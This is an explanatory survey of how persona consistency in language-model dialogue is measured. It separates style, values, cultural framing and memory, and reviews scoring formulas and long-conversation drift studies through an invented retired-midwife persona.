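# Persona consistency in language-model dialogue: testing style, values, cultural framing and memory separately

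## What a persona is and what it means to keep one

A persona is the character, role or identity that someone instructs a language model to adopt in dialogue, such as a history tutor or a companion with a name and a past. The instruction usually sits in the system prompt, the text that whoever deploys the model places before a conversation. Persona consistency is how well the model's replies keep fitting that character from one turn (a message and its reply) to the next. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for a change in persona-relevant behaviour as the conversation proceeds.

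Personas fail in different ways. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots as mental-health support, had spent months building a romantic companion on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When OpenAI withdrew the model, the companion began to deflect with lines like "we can't talk about that right now", and he described the persona as "lobotomized". He was complaining about its manner, because a companion that used to talk freely now sounded like a cautious generic assistant. A participant in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), which deals with how companions should use memory, complained that the AI had made up a romantic episode in a fictional character's past. The user had to tell it that no such episode existed. A character can make this kind of mistake while still speaking in its familiar voice. A single score for "staying in character" would drop in both cases without showing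 which fault had occurred.

### Who depends on it

People who use AI companions have the most obvious stake in a persona staying the same. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when one of 19 platforms altered or ended its users' companions. They describe their search as exploratory, so the true number is probably higher.

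Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues measured how users reacted to two such changes, as Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and the companion app Replika, comparing the 30 days before an update with the 30 days after. Replika's update, in February 2023, removed erotic role-play. ChatGPT's update, in August 2025, introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder than its predecessor. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum, and users wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". People who post on such forums are self-selected, and the researchers counted expressions of distress without assessing anyone clinically. Still, some users took the change in behaviour to mean that the chatbot they knew had been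 lost or replaced, even though the app still worked.

Members of the Reddit community analysed in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) also reported personality drift without an update, within a single, supposedly stable model version. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found that some users respond to such changes by writing behavioural instructions for the companion, in effect a persona they hope the model will keep, or by moving the companion to another platform.

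Persona consistency also matters in tutoring, medical training and social research. A tutor persona that starts by withholding answers is no longer tutoring if it later hands them over. Medical developers have models play doctors and patients, and a simulated patient who volunteers the diagnosis at turn 15 doesn't help a student who is learning to elicit it. Social scientists use synthetic personas to stand in for members of a population. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, argue that most of these personas are already too thin because they rest on coarse demographic attributes. Drift would add a second error, which researchers could easily mistake for a finding about public opinion.

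### How a persona reaches a model

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or part of one:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

A language model generates a reply one token at a time, computing each token from a single sequence that contains the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Developers train models to give the system prompt more authority than ordinary messages, but during a conversation the model has access to the persona only through that sequence. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) points out that the conversation therefore extends or overwrites the brief character sketch in the prompt. A user can shift the model into a different role without meaning to.

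Their analogy is the game of twenty questions. A model asked to think of an object doesn't settle on one. Each answer only has to fit the answers before it, and at the end the model names something that fits them all. If that last reply is regenerated, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. The unwritten details of a persona work the same way. If nothing in the context mentions siblings, a companion may have a brother in one sample of the reply and be an only child in the next. The reply the user receives then becomes part of the text that later replies have to match.

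The model keeps no separate record of who the persona is unless somebody builds one. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a hidden note naming the object would fix the twenty-questions case, and companion products do something similar when they save facts to a file and copy them back into the context. Even a good record helps only when it comes with the instruction to be that character. Fraile Navarro (2026) reports in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* that an agent called Paul kept its conversation history but lost its persona prompt to a software quirk, and often answered as the underlying assistant.

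Because of this dependence on context, testers can copy a conversation at any point, ask a question in the copy, and then discard the copy without affecting the original. A question asked this way is called a probe.

A persona can also come from training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters, because predicting human text requires it, and that later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. They stress that the Assistant is a character, distinct from the model that produces it, and they are unsure how complete their account is. The default assistant is the character a model shows when nobody has assigned it a persona.

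*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence of where this default lies relative to other roles. Lu and colleagues prompted three models to play 275 roles, averaged the internal activations for each role and looked for the main directions in which the roles differed. In all three models, the leading direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles like consultant and reviewer, with the default assistant almost at the consultant end. They conclude that training steers a model towards this region but "only loosely tethers" it there, and they call movement away from the Assistant "persona drift". A model assigned a different persona can instead move towards the default, which is how *Persistent Personas?* (2025) describes the loss of persona in long dialogues.

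A test of persona consistency needs a no-persona baseline, which is the same model given the same conversation and questions without the persona. If a tutor persona is patient at turn 50 but the baseline is just as patient, its patience is not evidence that the model has kept the persona.

### From speaker vectors to written profiles

Early neural chatbots had no persona. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) gives example answers from a system trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. The system said it lived in Los Angeles, then in Madrid, then in England. It said it was 16 when asked how old it was and 18 when asked its age. It chose the most likely reply given everyone in its training data, so its answers did not describe a single person.

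Their remedy was to build identity into the model. They gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a vector, a list of numbers that the system learned from that user's replies, and fed it into every step of generation. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, fell from 47.2 to 42.2, and human judges found the answers more consistent. The drawback is that people cannot read such a vector or write one for a character who has no tweets.

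*Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) describes each persona in short, plain sentences. Crowdworkers wrote 1,155 profiles of at least five sentences each ("I am a vegetarian. I like swimming."), and other crowdworkers acted them out in pairs, producing the 10,907 dialogues of the PersonaChat dataset. A system prompt that describes a character is much the same device. The paper also lists the lack of a consistent personality and the lack of long-term memory as separate faults of chatbots, a distinction that later work has often blurred.

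The word "persona" now has two meanings. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalisation, where the persona is a profile of the user to whom the model should adapt. Persona consistency concerns role-playing. A companion chatbot that remembers its user's allergies may be well personalised but still fail to keep its own persona.

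### Four properties

Li and colleagues treated a persona as a combination of background facts, language behaviour and interaction style. A finer division is more useful for testing, and an invented persona, Rosa Quispe, illustrates it. Rosa is a retired pharmacist in Arequipa, Peru, who tutors teenagers in chemistry. She speaks in short, plain sentences and would rather a student understand one reaction than finish the worksheet.

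- Style consistency means that the persona's way of speaking stays the same: vocabulary, sentence length, register, habits. At turn 40 Rosa still writes short, plain sentences, with none of the headings and bullet points that a default assistant likes.
- Value consistency means that the persona's priorities stay the same, in what it says it values and in what it advises or chooses. When a student begs for the answer to question six an hour before the deadline, Rosa still makes the student work through it.
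- Cultural framing is the society whose norms, references and assumptions the persona speaks from, and a consistent persona does not change it without reason. When a student mentions the start of the school year, Rosa takes it to mean March.
- Memory consistency is agreement with the persona's own history, with what either party said earlier and with the limits of what the persona could know. Rosa recalls that the exam is on Thursday, and she does not claim to have seen the paper.

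The categories overlap a little. If Rosa addresses a student's mother as *usted*, the formal Spanish "you", her choice reflects both register and local manners.

In all four areas, a model's stated persona (what it reports about its persona when asked) can differ from its enacted persona (what its other replies show). For example, Rosa might say that she always keeps things short, but answer other questions in 400 words.

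### What separate testing requires

If these properties are separately testable, each needs its own test, and there must be cases where one test's result changes while another's does not.

Separate scores for different aspects of a persona are easy to set up. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026) uses a judge model, a language model that scores another model's replies, to rate memory separately from speaking style. A reply in the wrong voice can therefore still get full marks for recalling the past correctly. *OSPD* (2026) uses one score for stable values and temperament, one for factual coherence and one for style, and accepts a dialogue only if all three reach 70. *PICon* (2026) evaluates only the consistency of what a persona asserts and suggests that style and personality may need their own criteria. But separate scores from one judge model are not necessarily independent, because the model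 may lower a reply's memory score on account of its tone.

Testers therefore need cases where the style and memory scores should differ. A tester could delete the sentence about Rosa's way of speaking but leave her history alone, in which case only the style score should fall. The tester then restores the sentence and removes the earlier message about Thursday's exam, and this time only the memory score should fall. If both scores fall both times, either the two properties are linked in that model or the tests are measuring the same thing, and more work is needed to tell which.

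User complaints suggest that such cases occur in real use. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, sorted 14,081 Reddit posts and comments about Replika by keyword and put 866 in a separate category for lost progress. The posts and comments all predate 2021, so they concern much weaker systems. In *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (2026), 17 participants mentioned the agent's memory when they talked about continuity, and 14 mentioned its stable personality and tone. The study codes these as separate themes.

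A model must also adopt a persona before it can keep it. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) checked simulated agents in their first two conversations, before much drift could build up, and found that fewer than half were faithful to their assigned values. A model that never adopted Rosa's priorities can still score as perfectly stable, so any test of whether a model keeps a persona needs to check at the start whether the model has adopted it.

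The four properties can be tested separately even if they are correlated, and there are signs that they are. In that same study, agents with a persuasive communication style had three to five times the odds of being unfaithful to their values, depending on the model, which suggests that style affects values. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped agents' accumulated memories but left their personas in place. The new memories were enough to shift the agents' measured behaviour. The paper describes memory and persona as coupled, because an agent experiences events and writes its memories of them under the same persona.

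*NepPlural* (2026) allows a rough check of whether models match different persona attributes independently, though its attributes differ from the four above. Native speakers judged 108 texts that models had written in the voice of assigned Nepali personas. The texts matched the persona's intent 59.3% of the time, its main driver 75.0%, its value orientation 69.4% and its emotional tone 76.9%. They matched all four 33.3% of the time, compared with the roughly 24% expected if the attributes were independent. The successes therefore cluster somewhat, which could be because the attributes support one another inside the model or because some personas were easier to play than others.

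## Turning a persona description into checkable claims

A paragraph describing a persona is a poor test standard on its own, because judges who ask whether a reply is "in character" must first decide which parts of the description matter. One judge may consider tone and another biography. To test style, values, cultural framing and memory separately, testers split the description into short claims, each about one thing, and check whether a reply supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.

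### A list of claims for one persona

Ngozi Eze is an invented persona who will serve as the worked example from here on. Suppose that her system prompt reads:

> You are Ngozi Eze, 62, a retired midwife from Enugu, Nigeria, who came to England as an adult and lives in Leeds. People talk to you for company and advice. You speak in short, dry sentences and plain prose. You put duty to family above ambition. You think people should ask relatives for help before professionals, and that your younger son is wrong to want a job in Dubai. You were raised Igbo Catholic, and Christmas still means taking the whole family back to the village. You trained in 1984 and have two sons. You know nothing about computers.

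Even a short prompt contains many claims. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, used a language model to split 211 character profiles into separate facts and got about 150 from a typical profile of 590 words. At that rate, Ngozi's 100-word prompt would contain about 25. They also found that models played a character about equally well from a structured form and from continuous prose, so a tester can leave the prompt as it is and use the list of claims only for scoring.

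Splitting the text exposes vague wording. "Trained in 1984" could mean that Ngozi started or qualified that year, and "short" has no number attached. The tester has to decide what such wording means beforehand, or the judge may interpret it differently from one reply to the next.

It also helps to write down what the opposite of each claim would look like. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each trait with a contrasting one that would lead to a different visible choice, without naming the trait in the task. A vegan persona, for instance, fills in a three-question meal survey in which every question offers two plant-based dishes and two with meat. The benchmark also excludes any task that a model could pass without the persona. By that standard, "Ngozi is kind" would be a useless claim, because the default assistant is kind too. A better test for Ngozi might be a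 message from a nurse whose father is ill and who has been offered a promotion in another city. A persona who put family first would tell her to stay, and one who put ambition first would tell her to go.

The table gives 13 claims drawn from the prompt.

| Property | Claim | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Most of her sentences have fewer than 15 words. | Fixed |
| Style | She writes plain prose, without headings or bullet points. | May change |
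| Style | Her humour is dry. | Gives way |
| Values | When family duty and ambition conflict, she puts family first. | Fixed |
| Values | She thinks her younger son is wrong to want a job in Dubai. | May change |
| Values | She tells people to ask relatives for help before professionals. | Gives way |
| Cultural framing | Her childhood stories come from Igbo Catholic life in Enugu. | Fixed |
| Cultural framing | She explains English customs as someone who learned them as an adult. | Fixed |
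| Cultural framing | She expects the whole family to go back to the village for Christmas. | May change |
| Memory | She began her midwifery training in 1984. | Fixed |
| Memory | She has two sons. | Fixed |
| Memory | She knows nothing about computers. | May change |
| Memory | She speaks of her years as a midwife as her own experience. | Gives way |

A fixed claim should hold at every turn. A claim marked "may change" can change if the conversation gives Ngozi a good reason. For example, she may use a bulleted list if a user asks for one, or know a little about computers once a user has taught her. A claim marked "gives way" yields when keeping it would endanger or deceive someone. If a pregnant user mentions heavy bleeding, Ngozi must tell her to get medical help at once, whatever she thinks about asking relatives first. If a user sincerely asks whether Ngozi is a real midwife, the reply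 must admit that she is an AI.

### Choosing which claims a reply should support

A good reply does not address most of these claims. If a user asks Ngozi when she trained, she should give the year, and she has no reason to bring up Dubai. Scoring every reply for support of all 13 claims would reward a character for reciting her biography, but if we checked only for contradictions, she could score well without ever revealing anything about herself.

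Peng and Shang (2024), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing*, avoid both problems by first working out which claims are relevant to the question. A relevant claim is "active", and the reply should support it. An irrelevant claim is "passive", and the reply only has to avoid contradicting it. In the strict version of their active-passive-constraint (APC) test, a reply passes only if it satisfies every claim in this sense. That is too strict for comparing systems, so they add up probabilities instead:

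APC = Σᵢ [ gᵢ · sᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) · (1 − cᵢ) ]

Here gᵢ is the probability that claim i is relevant to the question, sᵢ is the probability that the reply supports the claim, and cᵢ is the probability that the reply contradicts it.

This sum is misleadingly high for a long list, because a bland reply satisfies every irrelevant claim. GPT-4, playing Martin Luther King with only the name to go on, averaged 476.3 on a list of 599 statements, but replies that touched none of them would have averaged about 461. Peng and Shang therefore subtract the score of such a neutral reply, which leaves:

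ΔAPC = Σᵢ [ gᵢ · sᵢ − (1 − gᵢ) · cᵢ ]

The first term rewards support for relevant claims, and the second penalises contradiction of irrelevant ones. GPT-4 scored 15.1 when playing King, while ChatGPT scored −3.0 when playing Voldemort, which is worse than a completely neutral reply.

To illustrate the formula, suppose a user asks Ngozi when she started her training. The claim about her training has a 0.9 probability of being relevant, and the claim about her sons has a 0.1 probability. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity we assume the judge is certain whenever a reply supports or contradicts a claim.

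| Ngozi's reply | Training claim | Two-sons claim | ΔAPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eighty-four." | +0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| "Eighty-four. I never had children to slow me down." | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| "Long before you were born." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Ninety-five." | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The second and third replies get the same total, although one denies that her sons exist and the other is only evasive. Testers should therefore keep the scores for individual claims as well as the sum. The last row shows a weakness in the formula. A wrong answer to the user's question scores only 0.1 lower than an evasive one, because the penalty shrinks as a claim becomes more relevant. Anyone who uses ΔAPC to look for memory failures should count contradictions of relevant claims separately.

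Peng and Shang checked the score on three characters they had invented, so no model could know them from training. The score ranked seven role-playing systems much as human raters did. They tested only single questions, so following a persona over time requires scoring each reply and comparing early turns with late ones. They also acknowledge that the score gives every claim equal weight and that near-duplicate claims can bias it. If Ngozi's list had separate entries for her Catholic upbringing and for going to Mass as a child, her religion would count twice.

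The method suits facts better than style. The reply "Eighty-four." is a short sentence, but it doesn't state that Ngozi speaks in short sentences. Her way of speaking is also relevant to every question, so it makes more sense to count the words in her sentences than to ask whether a reply supports the claim.

Limits on what a character knows must be on the list of claims before anyone can test them. In Peng and Shang's example, a model playing Spartacus recommended books on C++ programming. When they added a statement that Spartacus has no idea of modern technology, the model replied that he couldn't help. They regard both replies as faithful to the description the model had at the time. This is why Ngozi's prompt mentions computers.

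Long replies need to be split up for scoring too. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes two essays GPT-4o wrote as someone neither extroverted nor introverted. One is even-tempered throughout. The other swings between loving company and wanting to be alone, and its extremes average out to the same neutral score. Shin and colleagues tell them apart by scoring each sentence. If Ngozi spends four sentences telling the nurse to stay with her father and a fifth telling her to think of her career, an overall score may hide the fifth.

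### Three standards for each line

The claims in the table all come from the prompt, but a conversation adds more. For example, Ngozi might say at turn 3 that her elder son is named Chidi, which no claim in the table covers. If she calls him Emeka at turn 12, she contradicts herself.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure consistency in three ways. In each, a judge model J returns 1 if two pieces of text are consistent and 0 if they aren't.

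Prompt-to-line consistency compares each of the speaker's T lines, r₁ to r_T, with the prompt P. The judge sees one line at a time, without the rest of the conversation:

prompt-to-line = (1/T) · Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

Line-to-line consistency compares each line, from the second onwards, with everything the same speaker said earlier. This time the judge sees the conversation but not the persona:

line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) · Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), where i < t

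Because the formula takes the minimum, a conflict with just one earlier line is enough to give a line 0.

For Q&A consistency, the judge writes K multiple-choice questions about the persona (five in the experiments), each with a correct answer aₖ. The speaker answers them at each point t in the dialogue, and the judge compares its answer âₜₖ with the correct one:

Q&A = (1/(T · K)) · Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

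These probe questions measure the stated persona. The speaker receives its description again each time it answers one, so it can do well on them and still abandon the persona in its ordinary replies.

Abdulhai and colleagues applied the measures to three small open models. Each model played a student with a particular learning style, a patient in therapy and a partner in open conversation. The main text reports about 800 dialogues per task, at lengths of 10, 20, 40 and 60 turns, but the appendix lists 1,200 for two of the tasks. They count each line by either speaker as a turn, so the persona speaks about 30 times in a 60-turn dialogue.

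| Role | Model | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Llama 8B | 0.824 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| Student | Gemma 2B | 0.511 | 0.928 | 0.870 |
| Student | Mistral 7B | 0.728 | 0.975 | 0.892 |
| Patient | Llama 8B | 0.657 | 0.681 | 0.779 |
| Patient | Gemma 2B | 0.665 | 0.984 | 0.854 |
| Patient | Mistral 7B | 0.863 | 0.964 | 0.810 |
| Open conversation | Llama 8B | 0.619 | 0.992 | 0.752 |
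| Open conversation | Gemma 2B | 0.871 | 0.900 | 0.780 |
| Open conversation | Mistral 7B | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.793 |

Line-to-line scores were 0.9 or higher in seven of the nine rows, while prompt-to-line scores fell as low as 0.511, when Gemma played students. Abdulhai and colleagues describe line-to-line consistency as uniformly high, but Llama scored only 0.681 when playing patients and 0.800 when playing students. Its line-to-line score for students was slightly lower than its prompt-to-line score (0.824).

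These averages don't show when a persona broke down, or whether the model ever adopted it. The paper also gives Llama's prompt-to-line scores by dialogue length. When Llama played a patient, its score fell from 0.738 in dialogues of 10 lines to 0.571 in dialogues of 60, which looks like drift. When it played a student, the score hardly changed (0.848 to 0.829). In open conversation the score rose from 0.488 to 0.714, so the inconsistency there started early.

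Judge errors may explain some of the low scores. In one published student dialogue, which scored 0.4, the judge marked three of the five lines as contradicting the persona, even though its explanation for each described the line as fitting the student's learning style. The judge agreed with human raters on 90% of the student lines in the prompt-to-line check, so this can't have happened constantly, but it is a reason not to rely much on small differences in score.

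Larger models also had trouble playing the patients. In a sample of 30 conversations, Qwen3-32B scored 0.973 as a student but 0.459 as a patient. More recent results in other settings are better. In *AgentPersonaBench*, the best of 20 model configurations acted in line with the assigned traits in 84.7% of tasks. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played characters in simulated stories. Their average scores for knowledge, relations and traits were between 87 and 96 out of 100, and scores did not decline in the typical run. The 2025 figures are therefore a poor guide to how well current models keep a persona, but they still show how far the three measures can diverge.

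### How a speaker can be consistent in the wrong character

The line-to-line formula doesn't include the prompt, so a speaker can leave the persona and still score perfectly. In one published dialogue, Ethan Thompson, according to his description, grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability for a brewery. Early in the conversation, he claims to come from the Pacific Northwest and work in search and rescue. When his partner asks about a difficult rescue, he describes climbing down a cliff to reach a hiker with a broken leg. He also answers her question about how he got involved with his organisation.

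Each of Ethan's answers fits the one before because the model is now matching its own false line, and his partner's questions keep building on it. Abdulhai and colleagues saw the same pattern in longer dialogues of up to 300 lines. For Llama and Mistral, prompt-to-line consistency gradually fell while line-to-line consistency rose, which they suggest is because out-of-character lines tend to agree with one another.

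Line-to-line scoring can even favour a speaker who persists in a mistake. Suppose Ngozi, who has two sons, says early on that she has only one. Her later lines agree with this if she repeats the mistake, but if she corrects it, every line that mentions both sons conflicts with the earlier one and scores 0, even though it is right.

Prompt-to-line scoring also misses some errors. The judge caught Ethan's first two false lines but passed the third, about how he joined the organisation, because on its own it sounds like something a keen environmentalist would say. The judge would also miss Ngozi renaming her elder son, since the prompt doesn't name him, and only the line-to-line measure would catch that.

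### Which changes are faults

All three measures count a departure from the prompt or from earlier lines as an error, but people change their minds, and a convincing character sometimes should too. Abdulhai and colleagues concede that their approach may penalise justified shifts in tone or perspective, especially in counselling and open conversation. They wanted to catch simulated patients who are "cured" after a few exchanges, but their measures could also penalise a patient who becomes a little more hopeful over a long and helpful session.

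A model can also fail by not updating a character as the story progresses. *PHASE-Tree* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "stale-state failure". Its example is Chandler Bing from *Friends*, who starts out afraid of commitment and ends up happily married. A model that has him mock commitment in a late scene gets his voice right but portrays him as he was earlier in the series. *ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by asking a character the same question at different points in a story. When a former bully asks Harry Potter for help, the expected answer is a refusal early in the series, hesitation in the middle and agreement later on. All six models tested did best when given an outline of the character's development up to that point, scoring 2.2 to 8.4 points more than with the next best kind of context.

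Tang and colleagues set different thresholds for changing different parts of a character. Name, gender and backstory never change. Personality and speaking style can change only after evidence from at least 16 episodes, including six highly significant events, whereas a single highly significant event can change a relationship or an occupation. They set these numbers by hand to suit the pace of long stories, so they aren't suitable for testing chatbots. The ordering is still useful, and others have arrived at something similar. The scoring guide in *EvolvingWorld* (2026) accepts a sudden change in core values only after a significant plot event, and *LifeSide* (2026) builds personas in which some fields are fixed while preferences can develop from existing traits.

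The markings on Ngozi's claims apply this idea to conversation. The tester scores fixed claims against the original prompt throughout. For claims that may change, the tester decides in advance what would count as a good reason and updates the claim only if one comes up. If a user explains that his own years in Dubai paid for his parents' care, Ngozi may soften towards her son's plan, because that reason fits her belief in family duty. If the user just repeats that she is wrong, she should hold her position. Once she has changed her mind for a good reason, the tester scores her against the new view, so returning to the old complaint 20 turns later would be a fault.

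Claims that give way need scoring in both directions. Ngozi fails if she jokes with a user who is in danger, and also if she drops her dry humour for good because one user was once in danger. Testers should mark these claims before they see any results, because a model's training can affect how it plays a character. Jun and colleagues found that all five open models they tested played immoral characters less faithfully than moral ones. In one model, this gap grew from 2.4 points to 9.7 after training on preferred answers. When a villain turns considerate halfway through a story, the model may be failing at the role or refusing something it ought to refuse, and a tester who hasn't marked the claim beforehand may be tempted to decide which after seeing the score.

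This answers only part of the objection. Someone still has to judge whether a reason was good enough, and two testers may disagree. Gradual change is harder to judge because there may be no single message that explains it. Over 50 turns with a lonely user, Ngozi might become warmer and less dry, either because a believable friendship has developed or because the model is returning to its default assistant style. Comparing her late replies with the no-persona baseline would help, since a friendship shouldn't make her sound increasingly like a model with no persona.

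## Building conversations long enough to show drift

To find out whether Ngozi still fits her list of claims at turn 40, a tester needs a 40-turn conversation and someone to play the user. The result depends on who plays the user, the subject, the length of the conversation and when the tester asks the test questions.

### Who plays the user

The simplest way to play the user is to follow a script. The tester writes 60 messages in advance and sends them in the same order to Ngozi and to the no-persona baseline, so a difference between their replies can't come from the user. But a script can't react, so if Ngozi asks how the user's mother is, the next message may be a request for a soup recipe. *SimulatorArena* (2025) describes conversations built on pre-written messages as unnatural and shallow.

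A second language model can play the user instead. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had models play students with ADHD who tell a friend about their school day, with another model as the friend. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 14 messages from each side. After every four messages, four judge models filled in an 18-item observer questionnaire on ADHD symptoms, without seeing the persona description. The judges rated ordinary conversation, so the student didn't need to answer test questions. The 200 conversations in which the student received no corrective prompts served as the control.

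Simulated users do react, but they are easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 human participants on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, which made the agents under test look more successful than they were with people. A persona test could have the same problem, since a user who never sulks or calls Ngozi a robot barely tests her consistency. The problem is also hard to spot by reading transcripts. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that a judge who sees one dialogue at a time can miss patterns that only appear across many, and compares simulated users with 1,000 real dialogues on the same tasks.

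Conversations with real users are the most realistic but the hardest to control, because a person who talks to Ngozi won't say the same things to the baseline. One compromise is to record a real conversation and replay it to different models up to a chosen point. Every model then gets the same history, but for most of them that history contains another model's replies.

### When both speakers are models

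A simulated user also makes a drop in Ngozi's score harder to explain. With every turn, the model playing her has a longer text to process and has read more of the simulated user's writing, and either could cause the drop.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) measured how strongly partners affect each other. They ran 20-turn debates between pairs of models and converted each reply to an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. As a control, each model debated a copy of itself. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the final replies from their same-model debates. The figure was 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, and slightly negative for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash.

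The models also influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners, while they picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. If Haiku played Ngozi's user, Ngozi might pick up the habit too, and a tester could easily blame the change on the conversation's length. Pairing a model with a copy of itself doesn't solve this, because in those debates each model still moved from a shared starting region towards its own endpoint.

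Sometimes a model takes over its partner's role altogether. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents negotiate with seller agents in more than 2,500 conversations. In one, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Depending on the model and the setting, agents lost their roles in this way in 5% to 70% of completed conversations, typically after seven or more agent turns. Shekkizhar and colleagues think a human partner would usually have corrected the mistake.

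A tester who wants to measure the effect of length should therefore use a fixed set of user messages, or at least repeat the test with several models playing the user. If Ngozi fades in the same way with all of them, the partner's style is less likely to be the cause.

### Subject, length and test points

Some topics move a model further than others. Lu and colleagues tracked internal activations over long conversations and saw drift from the default assistant most often in talk about philosophy and therapy, while coding conversations generally stayed stable. For an assigned persona, the more useful contrast is between talking about the persona and working on something else, and a test needs both. Questions about Enugu give the model a reason to draw on Ngozi's background, whereas it could write a weekly meal plan just as well without her.

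The length of a test conversation should match the intended use. Conversations of over 100 rounds are longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so most users never get that far, though people who keep a single thread going for months in a companion app might. Published lengths are hard to compare because researchers count differently. The ADHD conversations are reported as having 28 turns, but they have 14 if a turn is a message and its reply. In coding sessions, one user request can set off a long series of automated steps.

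Evenly spaced test points work well for a gradual decline, but they can miss a change in the first few turns. For a 60-turn conversation with Ngozi, testing before the conversation starts and then after turns 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 would cover both cases.

The tester should put each test question to a copy of the conversation. If the tester asks "Where did you grow up?" in the conversation itself at turn 10, Ngozi's answer stays in the context as a reminder that she comes from Enugu, which may help the model stay in character at turn 11. After eight such questions, the test has partly reinforced the persona it was meant to measure. An odd question could also disrupt the scene. Using copies avoids both problems and lets the tester ask the same question several times at the same point to see how much the answers vary by chance.

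Scoring these answers requires a reference point for "no change". *SPASM* (2026) asks a persona the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation at set turns, and measures the distance between the embeddings of each answer and the persona's baseline answer. This distance shows how far the answers have moved, but not in which direction. Ngozi might be turning into the default assistant, or she might only be wording the same view differently. The tester needs the no-persona baseline to tell these apart.

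### Eight characters over 100 rounds

*Persistent Personas?*, by Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, is the most thorough published test of assigned personas in long conversations. The researchers object that earlier studies of drift had two models talk to each other, which mixed the effect of conversation length with the models' influence on each other. They used a scripted user instead.

Seven models, from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, among them the vampire Lestat, the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000. Each model also went through the same conversations without a persona. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the model ("Where did you grow up, and how has that shaped who you are today?"). In the other half, the user made everyday requests taken from real chatbot conversations, such as a recipe for shortbread or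 a four-day trip to Lyon. Each script had 102 messages, and every model went through it in two shuffled orders, producing 36 dialogues per model.

They then had to find out how each model would answer hundreds of standard test questions at different points in a dialogue. Generating a new dialogue for every question would have cost far too much. Their solution, which they call dialogue conditioning, was to cut each finished dialogue at several points and place the resulting prefixes in front of every test question. For a dialogue of t rounds and n prefixes, the cuts fall at

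kᵢ = ⌊ i · t / (n − 1) ⌋, for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 102 rounds and ten prefixes, the model answers each question after 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 rounds. The first prefix is empty and gives the usual single-question test.

One of the question sets is a personality interview with 44 questions. Asking all of them at all ten points takes 440 replies, plus 102 for the shared dialogue. Generating a separate dialogue for each question at each point would take more than 22,000. The method also keeps test questions out of the dialogue, because each is asked in its own copy of the prefix.

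A judge model scored the replies within the dialogues from 1 to 5 for knowledge of the character's background, for style, and for staying in character, which meant not mentioning being a language model. All three scores fell over the course of the dialogues, and they fell faster in the task dialogues than in the interviews. Replies in the task dialogues were significantly worse than at the start from round 7 onwards, while the drop in the interviews became significant only in the final rounds. The difference between task dialogues and interviews remained when the researchers compared dialogues with the same number of tokens, so longer replies don't fully explain it.

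The style score also covers values. It is based on how well a reply reflects the character's "personality and values in content, tone, and interactional style". If the score falls, Lestat may have stopped sounding like himself or started giving considerate advice, so the score can't replace separate tests of style and values.

**The characters became more like the baseline.** In the personality interview, their answers moved away from their expected profiles and towards those of the same model with no persona. The researchers also looked for words and phrases that distinguished persona replies from baseline replies, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston, the conceited hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*. They found 41% fewer of these patterns after the full dialogue than at the start.

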